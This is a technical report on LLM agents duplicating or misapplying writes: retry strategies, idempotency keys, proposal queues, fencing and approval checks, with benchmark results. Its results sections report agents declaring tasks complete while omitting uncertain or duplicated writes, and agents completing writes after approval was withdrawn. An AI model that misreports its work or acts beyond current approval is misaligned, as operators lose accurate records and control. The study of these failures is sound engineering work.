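Suppose a write without a key times out at time *t*₀. Either the service never executes the request, or it executes it after a further delay δ. Reads may be out of date by a time λ. Take any strategy that always completes the task when the request is lost, and let *T* be the longest time it needs. The first proposition states that this strategy produces a duplicate whenever δ > *T* + λ. The proof has four steps:

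1. If the request is lost, the agent can complete the task only by sending it again, which it does by *t*₀ + *T* at the latest.
2. If the request is merely late, no read can show its effect before *t*₀ + δ. Until the agent resends, it therefore sees exactly what it would see if the request were lost.
3. The agent's decisions depend only on what it sees, so it resends in this situation too.
4. The original request then takes effect as well, which makes two.

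For example, if an agent always finishes within 10 minutes and its reads are up to 2 minutes out of date, it will duplicate any such write that arrives more than 12 minutes late.

An agent can avoid this by leaving some tasks unfinished and handing them to a person. It can also do so if the service guarantees that no request stays in transit longer than a known limit Δ. The agent then waits until *t*₀ + Δ + λ, by which time any effect must be visible, and reads back. Few services publish such a limit.

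The second proposition shows that one idempotency key is enough, provided the service executes each key at most once and answers repeats with the original result. If a batch stops halfway, a repeat with the same key must continue from that point. An agent that keeps resending with the same key until it gets an acknowledgement then causes exactly one effect, whatever happened to the first request. At most one copy takes effect because every copy, even a late one, carries the same key, and at least one does because the agent doesn't stop until the service confirms the write.

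This works only if the first attempt carried the key and the service still remembers it when the late copy arrives.

### Waiting compared with keys

To measure the effect of idempotency keys, Li changed the simulated services so that every write that could create a duplicate accepted a key. The tool descriptions explained the new option, and nothing else changed. Agents used keys in 98% of the runs with faults, and the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. It fell from 61% to 9% for late commits and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries. These averages cover four models, one of them weak, which is why the late-commit rate without keys is above 56%.

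Agents retried a timed-out write with its original key 432 times, and this never caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in a duplicate. In two cases an agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both caused duplicates. A runtime that assigns one key to each planned step, and overrides any key the model supplies, would prevent both missing and changed keys.

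Waiting was the main alternative to idempotency keys. A program in the runtime held each repeated write until a set time after the original request, plus the read-back lag. It then read back and sent the write only if the effect was missing. The table compares waiting with keys when commits arrive late, either by a fixed 90 seconds or by a long-tailed delay that is often short but can reach 2 hours. Times are average simulated minutes per run.

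| Strategy | Exactly-once, fixed delay | Time | Exactly-once, long-tailed delay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 3.2 | 42% | 2.9 |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | 3.8 | – | – |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes | – | – | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour | – | – | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, agent attaches them | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |
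| Keys on every write, runtime also attaches them | 93% | 1.5 | 94% | 1.5 |

With a fixed delay, waiting two minutes works even better than keys, because agents sometimes misuse the keys. With a long-tailed delay, even an hour's wait does worse than keys and takes far longer. In 18% of these cases, the original request was still in transit after an hour, and every resend then caused a duplicate. Waiting two hours would have covered every delay in the test, but only because Li capped the delays at that length. The percentages also depend on the distribution he chose.

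Waiting is therefore a good remedy only for a service that documents a short limit on delays.

### Automatic retries

Client libraries, which programs use to call web services, often repeat failed requests automatically. Li imitated this with a program that retried up to three times after a timeout, a server error or a "too many requests" reply, without notifying the model. Exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. In case C, such a library sends the second $80 credit before the model sees the timeout, so even a model that would read the order before retrying can't do so.

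Another version retried only after the codes 429 (too many requests) and 503 (service unavailable), which left success almost unchanged. In LIMBO, a service that sends either code has not executed the write. Developers should check when their client library retries by default, and turn off retries after timeouts and other server errors for any write without an idempotency key.

### A guard that promised to verify

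Li also tested a guard, a program in the runtime that attaches idempotency keys where the service accepts them and checks whether the earlier write took effect before it lets an agent repeat it. If the service offers no way to check, the guard blocks the repeat and refers the agent to the human operator, whom LIMBO simulates.

The guard raised exactly-once success for the weakest of four models from 59% to 76%. Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 77% because it already checked before retrying. For GPT-6 Sol, success fell from 79% to 76%. The guard had told the model that it would verify before any identical retry, and the model relied on this. After late commits, GPT-6 Sol escalated to the operator in 3% of runs, compared with 12% without the guard, and checked and retried in 88%, up from 59%. Duplicates after late commits rose from 50% to 71% because the guard's read-back, like the model's, couldn't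 detect a request in transit. Li recommends that a guard either attach keys silently or tell the model that the outcome is unknown without promising to resolve it.

Even a perfect guard would leave some duplicates. A version that could see the simulator's hidden state, including requests in transit, reached only 87%. Nearly all its remaining duplicates came from writes without keys that were delivered twice, which no program on the agent's side can prevent. When every write accepted a key, the ordinary guard reached 99%.

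### When reading back is worse than having no way to check

When an unkeyed write took effect despite the fault, the frontier models duplicated it 28% of the time if the read-back was up to date and 31% if it lagged. When the service offered no read-back, they duplicated it 13% of the time and asked the operator in 87% of cases. When they could read back, they usually did, and then trusted a result that could not show a late write.

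A lagging read-back matters most when only the reply is lost. Agents that read back before resending duplicated 13.4% of writes when the read-back lagged and 0.8% when it was up to date. Documenting the lag in the tool descriptions helps somewhat. When Li removed all information about lags from them, duplicates rose from 22% to 34% in a matched set of 216 runs.

This doesn't justify removing a read-back. The 13% comes from a single social platform, and the operator always gave a correct answer after 15 simulated minutes. A shop whose staff guess or take a day to reply would benefit much less. It is better to keep the read-back and have the tool state how old its data may be and that a missing credit doesn't prove the request failed.

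### Reports of completion

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs had a duplicate. The agent reported completion at the end of 90% of these runs, and in 80% it both reported completion and listed nothing in the report's field for uncertain operations.

The agents may be honest in these reports, since they aren't notified of a double delivery and a late request may take effect after their last check. But an agent that resent a write after a timeout could at least have listed that write as uncertain. The agents' reports will rarely mention double credits, so a shop that wants to find them has to search its own records.

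Agents were no more careful when a mistake would be permanent. After an unclear error, they repeated irreversible writes, such as emails, without checking first in 9.6% of runs, and reversible writes in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance.

### How far the results apply

LIMBO measures how agents respond to a fault, not how often faults happen in real services. If one write in 1,000 commits late and agents duplicate 56% of those, about one write in 1,800 ends in a duplicate from this cause. The experiment covered only twelve kinds of task, so its estimates are imprecise. The estimate of 25% for GPT-6 Astra after late commits, for instance, has a 95% interval from 13% to 42%.

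The instruction to perform each action exactly once also made agents more careful than they might be in practice. When Li removed it for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back can resolve and from 58% to 71% for late commits. For the resolvable faults, the rate rose from 29% to 51% among the weaker models and from 4% to 7% among the frontier models.

Li preregistered the main experiment, fixing his hypotheses and analyses before running it. He added several parts later: the services with keys on every write, the waiting strategies, the runs without the "exactly once" sentence, the guard with access to hidden state, and the separate analysis of faults that a read-back can and cannot resolve. Results from these additions need more caution, because a researcher who has seen some data can choose tests that look promising. Such selection is unlikely to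 explain the benefit of keys, which is large and also follows from the second proposition. One preregistered prediction clearly failed. Li expected the guard alone to cut duplicates to 2% in every production runtime, but they stayed at 28% to 29%.

### Other experiments on retries

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, report a much larger benefit from reading back. Their wrapper checks the outcome before each retry and attaches a key. They tested it with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks in 300 runs. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of runs with a duplicate from 72% to 20% when the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message, and from 76% to 20% when it had to record an invoice.

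Much of the difference comes from the unprotected agents used for comparison. Mansoor and colleagues told theirs to retry without checking and to leave out keys, whereas the agents in LIMBO were free to check. When Li added a similar wrapper to four models, exactly-once success rose from 59% to 62% for the weakest and changed by at most one percentage point for the others. A wrapper that checks before retrying therefore helps mainly agents that would otherwise retry blindly.

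In a smaller test, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version of the wrapper that read back but never retried. It produced duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper, and completed more tasks. The samples are too small to establish which version is better, but the result shows that retrying has drawbacks even after a check. The faults they tested included timeouts and lagging reads but no separate late commit, so the study cannot show how the wrapper handles case D.

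In *Did It Happen?*, Sun (2026) compared pairs of runs with the same timeout. The service had secretly executed the request in only one run of each pair. Li adopted this design for LIMBO. According to Li's summary, Sun tested five models on 81 kinds of software engineering task, and the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun's study left out lagging reads and partly completed writes, so it cannot show when a status query misleads an agent.

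IdempotencyBench (Gopnal Swamy, 2026) also counts effects in a hidden ledger, but its reported results come from scripted agents. According to Li, these results show that idempotency keys prevent duplicate writes only if they stay the same across retries. Results from scripted agents don't measure how often a language model would keep the same key. LIMBO adds evidence on this, with 432 successful retries and 58 missing or changed keys.

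*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) also shows the importance of the service's interface. It tested two small Llama models on twelve tasks in which the reply to a successful write was lost. Plain retrying caused duplicates in 53% of trials. Attaching a key to every write lowered this only to 45%, because only three of the twelve services recognised keys. There were no duplicates on those three. Keeping a local journal of attempted writes hardly helped (52%), because the journal could not show whether the service had executed the last request.

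Preventing duplicates does not establish whether a write took effect. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed 96 saved model responses while crashing the runtime at chosen moments. In 200 trials that each paired a crash with a repeated request, the full system never duplicated an effect, while each of three simpler systems did so 117 times. Xu then switched off the step that checks the outcome with the target service after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes that came after the write, the runtime could not determine whether the write had taken effect. This runtime reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and does not resend it. Resending with the same idempotency key would settle the question if the service returns the original result for a repeated key.

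How well a model uses a key can depend on small details of the prompt. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models the original key after a timeout, explained that only this key would prevent a duplicate, and also showed them a second, invalid key. When they labelled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the original key in only 10 of 40 decisions, used the invalid one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. When they labelled it "Alternative key string", Luna used the original key in 39 of 40. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra always chose correctly. The test covers only four tasks with reasoning switched off, but the results are another reason to let the runtime attach the key.

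Liu and colleagues also show that one cautious decision is weak evidence of how an agent will behave over a whole task. In a supporting test, GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 decisions. In LIMBO, where it could make up to 40 tool calls per run, the same model duplicated 65% of late commits. The tasks and settings differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent that declines to retry at first has many later chances to resend the write.

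## Queueing proposed changes and applying them through one program

A revision check, condition check or idempotency key protects the data only if every tool that writes uses it. A developer can make this certain by taking away the agent's right to write. The model can then only add proposals to a queue, and a separate program, the applier, checks each proposal and makes the change. In a database, permissions enforce the separation. The main ones for the shop are:

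```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO agent;
GRANT INSERT ON proposals TO agent;
GRANT SELECT, UPDATE ON orders TO applier;
```

Even an agent that writes its own SQL cannot change order 4412 with this account, except by proposing a change.

### What a proposal contains

| Field | Example | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal number | 901 | The queue |
| Target | Order 4412 | The model |
| Exact change | Add one credit of $80 | The model |
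| Revision read | 17 | The runtime |
| Conditions | The order is late and has no credit | The developer of the credit tool |
| Idempotency key | `8d1f0c52…` | The runtime |
| Author | Customer-service agent 3 | The queue, from the agent's login |
| Expiry | 15 minutes after submission | The developer of the credit tool |

A proposed change has to specify an exact operation, such as adding $80 to an order, because the applier is an ordinary program and can't interpret an instruction like "compensate the customer".

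The proposal number identifies one request, while the idempotency key identifies the intended action. If the applier rejects proposal 901 and the agent submits a corrected version, the new proposal gets a new number but keeps the same key.

### The apply procedure

```text
apply(p):
  1. Begin a transaction and lock proposal p in the queue.
     If p already has a final status, return that status.
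  2. Look up p's key among its author's keys.
     Found with the same content: mark p "duplicate",
       commit, and return the stored result.
     Found with different content: refuse p.
  3. Check that p is well formed and has not expired, and
     that its author may make this change now.
  4. Lock the target. Compare its revision and test the
     conditions, as the rules for this action require.
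  5. Make the change and raise the target's revision.
  6. Store the result with the key and mark p "applied".
  7. Commit.
```

To refuse p: mark it "refused" with the reason, store
  nothing under its key, and commit.
After a crash: the database undoes the whole transaction,
  and p stays in the queue.
```

If several appliers run at once, the table of keys must also reject duplicate keys, so that two appliers can't both find a key missing and apply the same change.

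Suppose the shop's rule for credits is to test the conditions and keep the revision only for the record. The cases then go as follows:

- **Case A:** the colleague's note has moved the order to revision 18. In step 4 the order is still late and has no credit, so the applier adds the $80.
- **Case B:** the colleague has already granted $80. The condition fails in step 4, and the applier refuses the proposal.
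- **Case C:** the queue stores the proposal, but its confirmation gets lost, so the runtime submits the proposal again with the same key. The applier applies the first copy. For the second, it finds the key in step 2 and returns "Credit granted".

In case D, the delayed copy reaches the queue after the applier has applied the other copy, and step 2 catches it in the same way.

Queueing creates a new risk that the agent will think a change has been applied when the queue has only received the proposal, which the applier may still refuse. The tool should therefore reply with something like "Submitted, not yet applied". Otherwise, the agent may promise the customer a credit that never arrives.

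### What changes while a proposal waits

The applier handles proposals for the same order one at a time, so two agents can't interleave their changes. Proposals for different orders can still run in parallel. People can also review a queued change before the applier makes it. The queue's table is a single record of what the agents asked for, including everything the applier refused.

But queueing proposals doesn't make them correct. The first proposal in the queue may be based on the oldest data, and each proposal's data gets older while it waits. If an order changes six times an hour on average, the chance that it changes during a ten-minute wait is 63%. A check when a proposal enters the queue can reject those bound to fail early, but the applier has to repeat it.

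Permissions can also change during the wait. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes between checking them when a workflow starts, at each access to data, and before returning results. It argues strongly against checking only at the start, since an agent can do a lot between losing a permission and the next check.

A product with separate calls for proposing and applying doesn't necessarily detect changed data. PerSQL's *Failure modes* describes such a pair of calls in a database service for agents. The `propose` call validates an SQL statement, estimates how many rows it will affect and returns a single-use token. The `apply` call redeems the token, which by default expires after ten minutes and works only for the same caller and database. The documentation lists refusals for expired, used and misdirected tokens, but not for rows that have changed since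 the proposal. In case B, a proposed statement that simply adds $80 would presumably go through, so the agent's tool should include the condition `credit = 0` in the statement.

### Repeated, dependent and failing proposals

Most queues can deliver the same item twice. If the applier commits a credit and crashes before acknowledging the proposal, the queue delivers it again, to the next applier. The stored status and key prevent a second credit.

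Refusals need a stored status as well. Suppose the applier refuses the agent's credit in case B, and the agent tells the customer that the colleague's $80 is all they will get. The colleague then reverses that credit and arranges a refund instead. If the queue delivers the old proposal again, its condition now holds, and without a stored refusal the applier would issue a credit that the agent has given up on. For this reason, the Continuity Kernel in *Beyond Memory* (He and Yu, 2026), an applier for an agent's own stored memory and settings, gives each proposal number one permanent outcome. A new attempt needs a new number. The effect has a separate identifier, which can belong to only one accepted proposal.

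A proposal may also depend on another one. For example, an agent might propose cancelling a replacement parcel and issuing an $80 credit instead. If the parcel has already left, the applier rejects the cancellation, and the credit should not go through either. The simplest solution is to put both changes in one proposal, so that the applier makes both or neither. Otherwise, the second proposal needs a field that names the first, and the applier holds the second until it has applied the first.

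Two proposals for the same record can conflict even when both are correct, because applying the first raises the record's revision above the one the second expects. Santos-Grueiro observed this with LangChain, a framework for building agents. All five models he tested put two writes, both approved at version 7 of a ticket, into one message, and LangChain applied both. When the ticket service checked the version at the moment of each write, it refused the second write every time, because the first had moved the ticket to version 8. Three models then obtained a new approval, one stopped after rereading the ticket, and the smallest grouped its calls again and never completed the second write. If the agent intends the two changes as a sequence, the second proposal could instead expect whatever revision the first one produces.

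A refusal is final, but a badly formed proposal that crashes the applier can block the queue. The database undoes the transaction, the queue delivers the proposal again, and the applier crashes again while everything else waits. The applier should count attempts in a separate transaction, which the crash doesn't undo, and after perhaps five failures move the proposal to a list for a person to examine. The Continuity Kernel also checks for permanent faults before it reports missing evidence, so an invalid proposal can't keep coming back labelled as incomplete.

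Agents can cause a similar loop by submitting one useless proposal after another. *PatchBoard* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an applier that counts consecutive invalid proposals, changes that have no effect, and reversions to an earlier state. Past a set limit, it can stop the task or call another agent. It halted 96% of the loops the researchers deliberately introduced, compared with 39% and 12% for two simpler systems with shared memory.

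### A replaced applier that wakes up

If the applier stops responding, a supervising program starts another one. But the first may only have paused:

- **0 seconds:** applier 1 takes the $80 proposal from the queue, and its machine freezes before the transaction begins.
- **30 seconds:** the supervisor assumes that applier 1 has crashed. It starts applier 2, which has a new rule limiting credits to $50.
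- **60 seconds:** applier 1 wakes up and applies the $80 credit under the old limit.

The key is new, the order hasn't changed and the conditions hold, so none of the other checks stops applier 1. A fencing number does. The database stores the number of the current applier, and the supervisor raises it from 5 to 6 before starting the replacement. Every apply transaction begins by confirming its number:

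```sql
SELECT epoch FROM current_applier
WHERE epoch = 5
FOR SHARE;
-- Continue only if this returns a row.
```

When applier 1 resumes, the query returns nothing, so the applier has to stop. The `FOR SHARE` lock prevents the supervisor from raising the number in the middle of a transaction. If applier 1 freezes while it holds that lock, the supervisor has to wait, so the database also needs a time limit for idle transactions.

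He and Yu's kernel fences the old writer before activating the new one. No writer is active in between, which He and Yu accept because it prevents a crash during the handover from leaving two active writers. If an operator chooses a different replacement partway through, the fencing number goes up again, which also shuts out the abandoned replacement.

Fencing works only if the receiving system checks the fencing number. An outside payment company doesn't track which applier is current, so each payment request still needs an idempotency key to prevent a retry from making a second payment.

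### The transactional outbox

The applier's transaction can't include a card refund, so a crash could leave the order and the payment company's records in disagreement. A transactional outbox, the table that Munjal recommends for emails, lets the shop finish the refund after a crash:

1. The applier marks the order "refund pending" and adds the refund, with its own key, to the outbox. Both changes are in the transaction that applies the proposal.
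2. A separate program, the sender, reads the outbox and sends the refund to the payment company with that key.
3. The sender records the company's answer and marks the order "refunded" or "refund failed".

If the sender crashes between steps 2 and 3, it sends the refund again with the same key. The blog post *Semantic transactions* claims that most agent runtimes skip the outbox and treat a tool call and its effect as one event.

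The outbox guarantees that the shop's refund request won't be lost, but not that the payment company will carry it out. He and Yu stress that no local protocol can make an irreversible action atomic with an unrelated remote system. The outbox is also a second queue, so refunds can go out of date in it. For example, a colleague may settle the matter in another way while the payment company is down for an hour. The sender should check that the refund is still pending just before sending it, and the colleague's tool should cancel the pending refund before doing anything else. If the refund has already been sent, the tool has to wait for the payment company's answer.

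### Human approval as a queue

When an agent's action needs a person's approval, it is in effect queued until that person decides. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* states the rule for such approvals: "Approval binds one exact effect to one exact state, never a goal." For example, a manager who approves an $80 credit for order 4412 at revision 17 hasn't approved a $90 credit, a credit on order 4413, or a second credit after a colleague has granted one.

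Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for managing servers and other infrastructure, has long followed this rule. HashiCorp's tutorial shows how to save a plan of the intended changes to a file, review it, and apply that same file later. According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the file also records the lineage and serial of Terraform's state, which is its record of the infrastructure it manages. The lineage identifies which state the plan belongs to, and the serial increases with every new version. Both must exactly match the latest state when someone applies the plan. If the serial differs, Terraform refuses to apply the plan because "the state was changed by another operation after the plan was created", according to the error message quoted in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*.

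This revision check covers the whole state, so like other checks of that kind, it sometimes blocks plans unnecessarily. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* explains that Terraform may reject a plan even if nothing meaningful has changed, for instance after someone has only edited the state record. The check also misses some real changes. If an administrator alters a server directly through the cloud provider's website, the serial stays the same until Terraform next updates its record.

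### Commit-time authorization

A revision check also passes if the manager has withdrawn approval for the credit, because this doesn't change the order. Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, under which a write needs a complete and current justification at the moment it takes effect. A justification has up to five parts:

- **Grant:** an approval that nobody has withdrawn.
- **Premises:** the facts the approval depends on, such as the order's revision.
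- **Dependencies:** earlier steps that must be complete.
- **Binding:** a match between the approved change and the one about to happen.
- **Eligibility:** confirmation that nobody has cancelled this branch of the task.

All the parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose one manager approves the credit at revision 17, and the order then moves to revision 18. A second manager approves the credit at revision 18 but later withdraws that approval. A program that checks each part separately finds a live approval (the first manager's) and an approval that names the current revision (the second manager's). Both checks pass, even though no live approval covers the credit at revision 18. The program tested whether each part is valid in some justification (∀ part ∃ *J*), but the rule requires a single justification in which every part is valid (∃ *J* ∀ part).

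Santos-Grueiro constructed the mixed-approval example, but simpler failures have occurred in real products. He examined 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12, the product did something that the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with hidden arguments. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a relevant change, as when OpenClaw ran a queued action after the operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are useful as examples of how approvals fail but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

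LangChain's approval feature pauses a write for a person's decision, then runs it without rereading the approval or the data. Santos-Grueiro changed either the approval or the data during the pause in 23 runs, and all 28 waiting writes went through without valid approval. When he added a check before the tool and another inside the ticket service's write transaction, the same writes all failed.

Agents seldom noticed such changes, although their prompt allowed a write only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Each model faced 36 of these changes per setting. Without any signal, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 unauthorized writes and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. With an immediate notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed one and Sonnet 5.5 none. A tool for looking up the status helped GPT-5.6 Sol almost as much, with two unauthorized writes, but Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12 runs and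 still completed 22 unauthorized writes. A notice can't help if the approval ends after the model's last step, so the final check has to happen at the time of the write.

That check is harder when one service stores the approvals and another stores the data. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a single-use permit that the approval service issues for one exact change at one revision. The data service uses it up in the same transaction as the write. He compared this with simpler methods in 300 runs, and every run of the same case and method gave the same result:

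| Method | Approval withdrawn before the first check | Approval withdrawn after the first check |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Revision check | Write goes through | Write goes through |
| Reread both services, then write | Refused | Write goes through |
| Reservation | Refused | Refused |

All the methods let valid writes through. In these runs, however, the manager always withdrew approval before the approval service issued the reservation. A reservation that already exists stays usable until it expires, even if the manager then withdraws approval. If it lasts for τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the write can happen at most τ + 2ε after the approval service issued the reservation.

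A short reservation lifetime limits this risk and can still give most writes enough time to finish. With 16 programs writing to different records across two machines, about 97% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime. When all 16 held reservations for the same record, only one could succeed, however long the lifetime, because its write raised the record's revision.

A program can recheck approvals and ask the person again only when something the approval depends on has changed. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests cause fatigue and lead people to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions, while too few leave old approvals in force.

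*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each queued authorization carry the number of the authority epoch in which it was issued. The program that enforces access refuses the authorization if the current epoch is different. This check will block more harmless requests when the epoch has a broader scope. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, epoch counters covering a whole service refused nine harmless writes that checks limited to the relevant facts allowed.

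### PatchBoard, OpenKedge, the Continuity Kernel and AstronOS

In four recent systems, language models send their changes to a separate program that applies them to the data. The systems protect different kinds of data, and their developers tested different things.

| System | What it protects | Protection against stale proposals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchBoard | A document shared by several agents | Tests that an agent includes in its proposal | 630 task runs and 1,000 injected faults, none of them a stale proposal |
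| OpenKedge | Business records and cloud resources | Policy rules that use the current state | Simulated scenarios and a load test |
| Continuity Kernel | An agent's memory, settings and permissions | Exact comparison with the latest accepted state | Search of a simplified software model |
| AstronOS | The record of a long task | Comparison of revisions, on some paths | 150 task runs without competing writers |

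In **PatchBoard**, agents propose changes to a structured document in JSON Patch, a standard format for listing edits. A deterministic kernel, the only program that can change the document, applies each patch to a temporary copy. It accepts the patch if the agent may edit those fields and the result fits the document's schema and rules. Agents can detect outdated data with JSON Patch's `test` operation, which makes a patch fail unless a field has a stated value. The paper describes this check as optional, and an outdated patch can pass if the model leaves it out, so it would be safer for the runtime to add it.

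When Zhang and colleagues tested PatchBoard on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it completed 84.6% of 630 runs, compared with 61.6% for Flock and 30.8% for LangGraph, two other systems for coordinating agents. Much of this gain may be unrelated to safe writing, because removing the feature that shows each agent only the relevant part of the document lowered the success rate about as much as removing the patch format.

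The injected faults are better evidence about the kernel. The kernel rejected every malformed or unauthorized change, whereas a structured shared memory without it accepted 52% of the unauthorized ones. The kernel still accepted 43% of false statements that were in the correct format.

In *OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026), agents submit the outcome they want, and a policy engine approves the request, rejects it or refers it to a person. One rule forbids agents with low trust scores from changing a shop's opening status within an hour of the owner changing it. For an approved request, the system creates a contract *C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*), where *a* is the permitted action, *R* the resource and *T* the time limit. The program that carries out the action gets temporary credentials that allow only what the contract permits. An agent approved to shut down one server therefore can't shut down another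 by mistake.

The credentials limit what an action can do but don't ensure that it is still appropriate. In the published design, the policy check comes before the call to the cloud provider, so a server that was idle during the check could be in use when the call arrives. A short time limit narrows the gap between the check and the call.

In simulations, OpenKedge rejected proposals to delete a server that other services needed and to cut capacity during peak traffic. With 10,000 proposals, repeated runs gave identical results, and a policy decision took 11 milliseconds on average. He and Yu report no error rates and no comparison with another system, so the results show that the design can run quickly but not how reliably it separates safe from unsafe changes.

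**The Continuity Kernel**, by the same two researchers, specifies the apply procedure in much more detail. Slow work, such as calling a model or waiting for a person, comes first. A short transaction then runs 17 checks and ends in one of four outcomes: Commit, Reject, Quarantine (keep the proposal outside the accepted state) or Defer (necessary evidence is unavailable). Only Commit changes the accepted state.

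The kernel checks permissions as they stood before the proposal. Otherwise an agent could submit one proposal that both gives it the right to edit a policy and edits that policy.

He and Yu tested the rules with a program that tried every sequence of up to seven steps in a small model of the system. It reached 2,808,230 different states, and none broke a rule. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent with each other within those limits. The model treats the final transaction as a single step that can't fail halfway, so the search did not test what happens when a real database crashes or has a fault.

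*AstronOS* (Nie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a versioned record for each long task, so a new model session can continue where the last one stopped. A model's output is only a candidate until the system has checked and saved it. Under the specification, a candidate based on an old version fails unless the system rebuilds the change on the current version and repeats every check.

The software does less than the specification requires. Only results from the central analysis service must state the version they started from, which exempts tasks that run on a user's own computer. If another writer saves first, the storage layer merges the change into the newer record and may not repeat all the checks. This prevents lost updates but could accept a decision that the newer record contradicts.

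In the experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol planned software updates, either in one session or over three sessions with new information in each. It passed 28 of 30 runs with AstronOS and 14 to 16 with each of four other methods of carrying earlier results forward. The whole advantage came from the three-session tasks, where it passed 14 of 15 runs with AstronOS and at most two with any other method. These results measure how well a plan survives from one session to the next, but they provide no evidence about conflicting writes because nobody else was changing the record.

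## Refusing the write when a check fails

An applier's checks are sometimes inconclusive, for example when a proposal arrives without a revision or the service that stores permissions is down. An applier that fails closed changes nothing in these cases.

The principle that a system should refuse access unless it finds a reason to permit it comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call it fail-safe defaults and credit it to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Their main argument is that a mistake in a program that checks for permission tends to block legitimate requests, which people soon notice, while a mistake in one that checks for reasons to refuse tends to let requests through, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

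*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* describes an unnoticed mistake in STORM, a research agent. STORM asks a model to say whether a user's topic is appropriate by answering "Yes." or "No.". The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so it approves the topic if the model replies with a lowercase "no" or refuses to answer. Checking for "Yes" instead would have rejected the topic in both cases.

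Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has an optional check that asks a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the check returns "allow". Two later guards would block the call if they received an error, but the check has already turned the error into an approval. A study of 40 agent systems found similar handling in 30 of them.

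### What the applier does in each case

The table is for an action, such as deleting a customer's account, that needs both a matching revision and true conditions. The applier looks up the idempotency key before it checks anything else.

| What the applier finds | Does it write? | What it reports | Is a retry allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision matches, conditions true | Yes | Applied, with the new revision | Not needed |
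| Revision differs | No | Refused: the record has changed, with the current data | Only as a new proposal, after a new decision |
| Revision missing | No | Refused: no revision given | After the agent has read the record |
| Condition false | No | Refused: the condition that failed and the current value | Only as a new proposal, after a new decision |
| Condition cannot be evaluated | No | Undecided: the missing fact | Yes, unchanged, once the fact is available |
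| Checking service down | No | Undecided: the service that is down | Yes, unchanged, until the proposal expires |
| Key seen before, same content | No | The stored result | Not needed |
| Outcome unknown | An earlier attempt may have | Unknown: the change may have taken effect | Only with the same key and content |

An undecided proposal can stay in the queue, and the applier can retry it without involving the model, as long as it repeats every check.

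A program that treats a condition it cannot evaluate as false can let through a write it should refuse. Suppose the shop grants a credit only if the payment company has *not* already refunded the customer. If the lookup fails and the program treats this as "no refund found", the condition becomes true and the shop grants the credit. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that prevents this. It checks each tool call against formal rules and allows the call only if every relevant part of the rules ran without an error.

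SQL needs similar care. If the `late` column is empty for order 4412, the condition `late = true` doesn't match and the database changes nothing. But a `NOT EXISTS` condition on a table of refunds is true if last night's import failed and left the table empty, so the applier should also check that the import succeeded. Since an empty `late` column and a false one both result in zero changed rows, the applier needs a separate query to report which it was.

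### Why a refusal is different from an unknown outcome

A refusal means the proposal changed nothing, but after an unknown outcome, the proposal may have been applied. If a tool reports both as "failed", the agent can't tell whether it is safe to try something else.

Suppose an agent requests an $80 card refund and the tool returns "failed". If the applier refused the refund, the agent can offer an $80 store credit instead. But if the request to the payment company timed out, the refund may have gone through, in which case the store credit would compensate the customer twice. An idempotency key wouldn't prevent this, because the refund and the credit are different actions.

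Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if an idempotency key guarantees that it is harmless or something proves that the first attempt did not execute. A refusal counts as proof, unlike a timeout. LeanGuard therefore records a reservation before each tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, it keeps the reservation, along with any quota the action used, and doesn't retry automatically. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) has similar rules for runtimes. The runtime logs a call with side effects before starting the tool. If a crash leaves the log without a result, the conversation waits until a person determines what happened.

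The applier can also lose its connection to the database during the final commit, leaving it unclear whether the credit went through. It can then run the apply procedure again. The lock on the proposal makes the second run wait until the first transaction has ended, and the proposal's status then shows whether that transaction committed. This works because the credit and the status are in the same database, whereas a payment company's refund is recorded outside it.

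### Results for a batch

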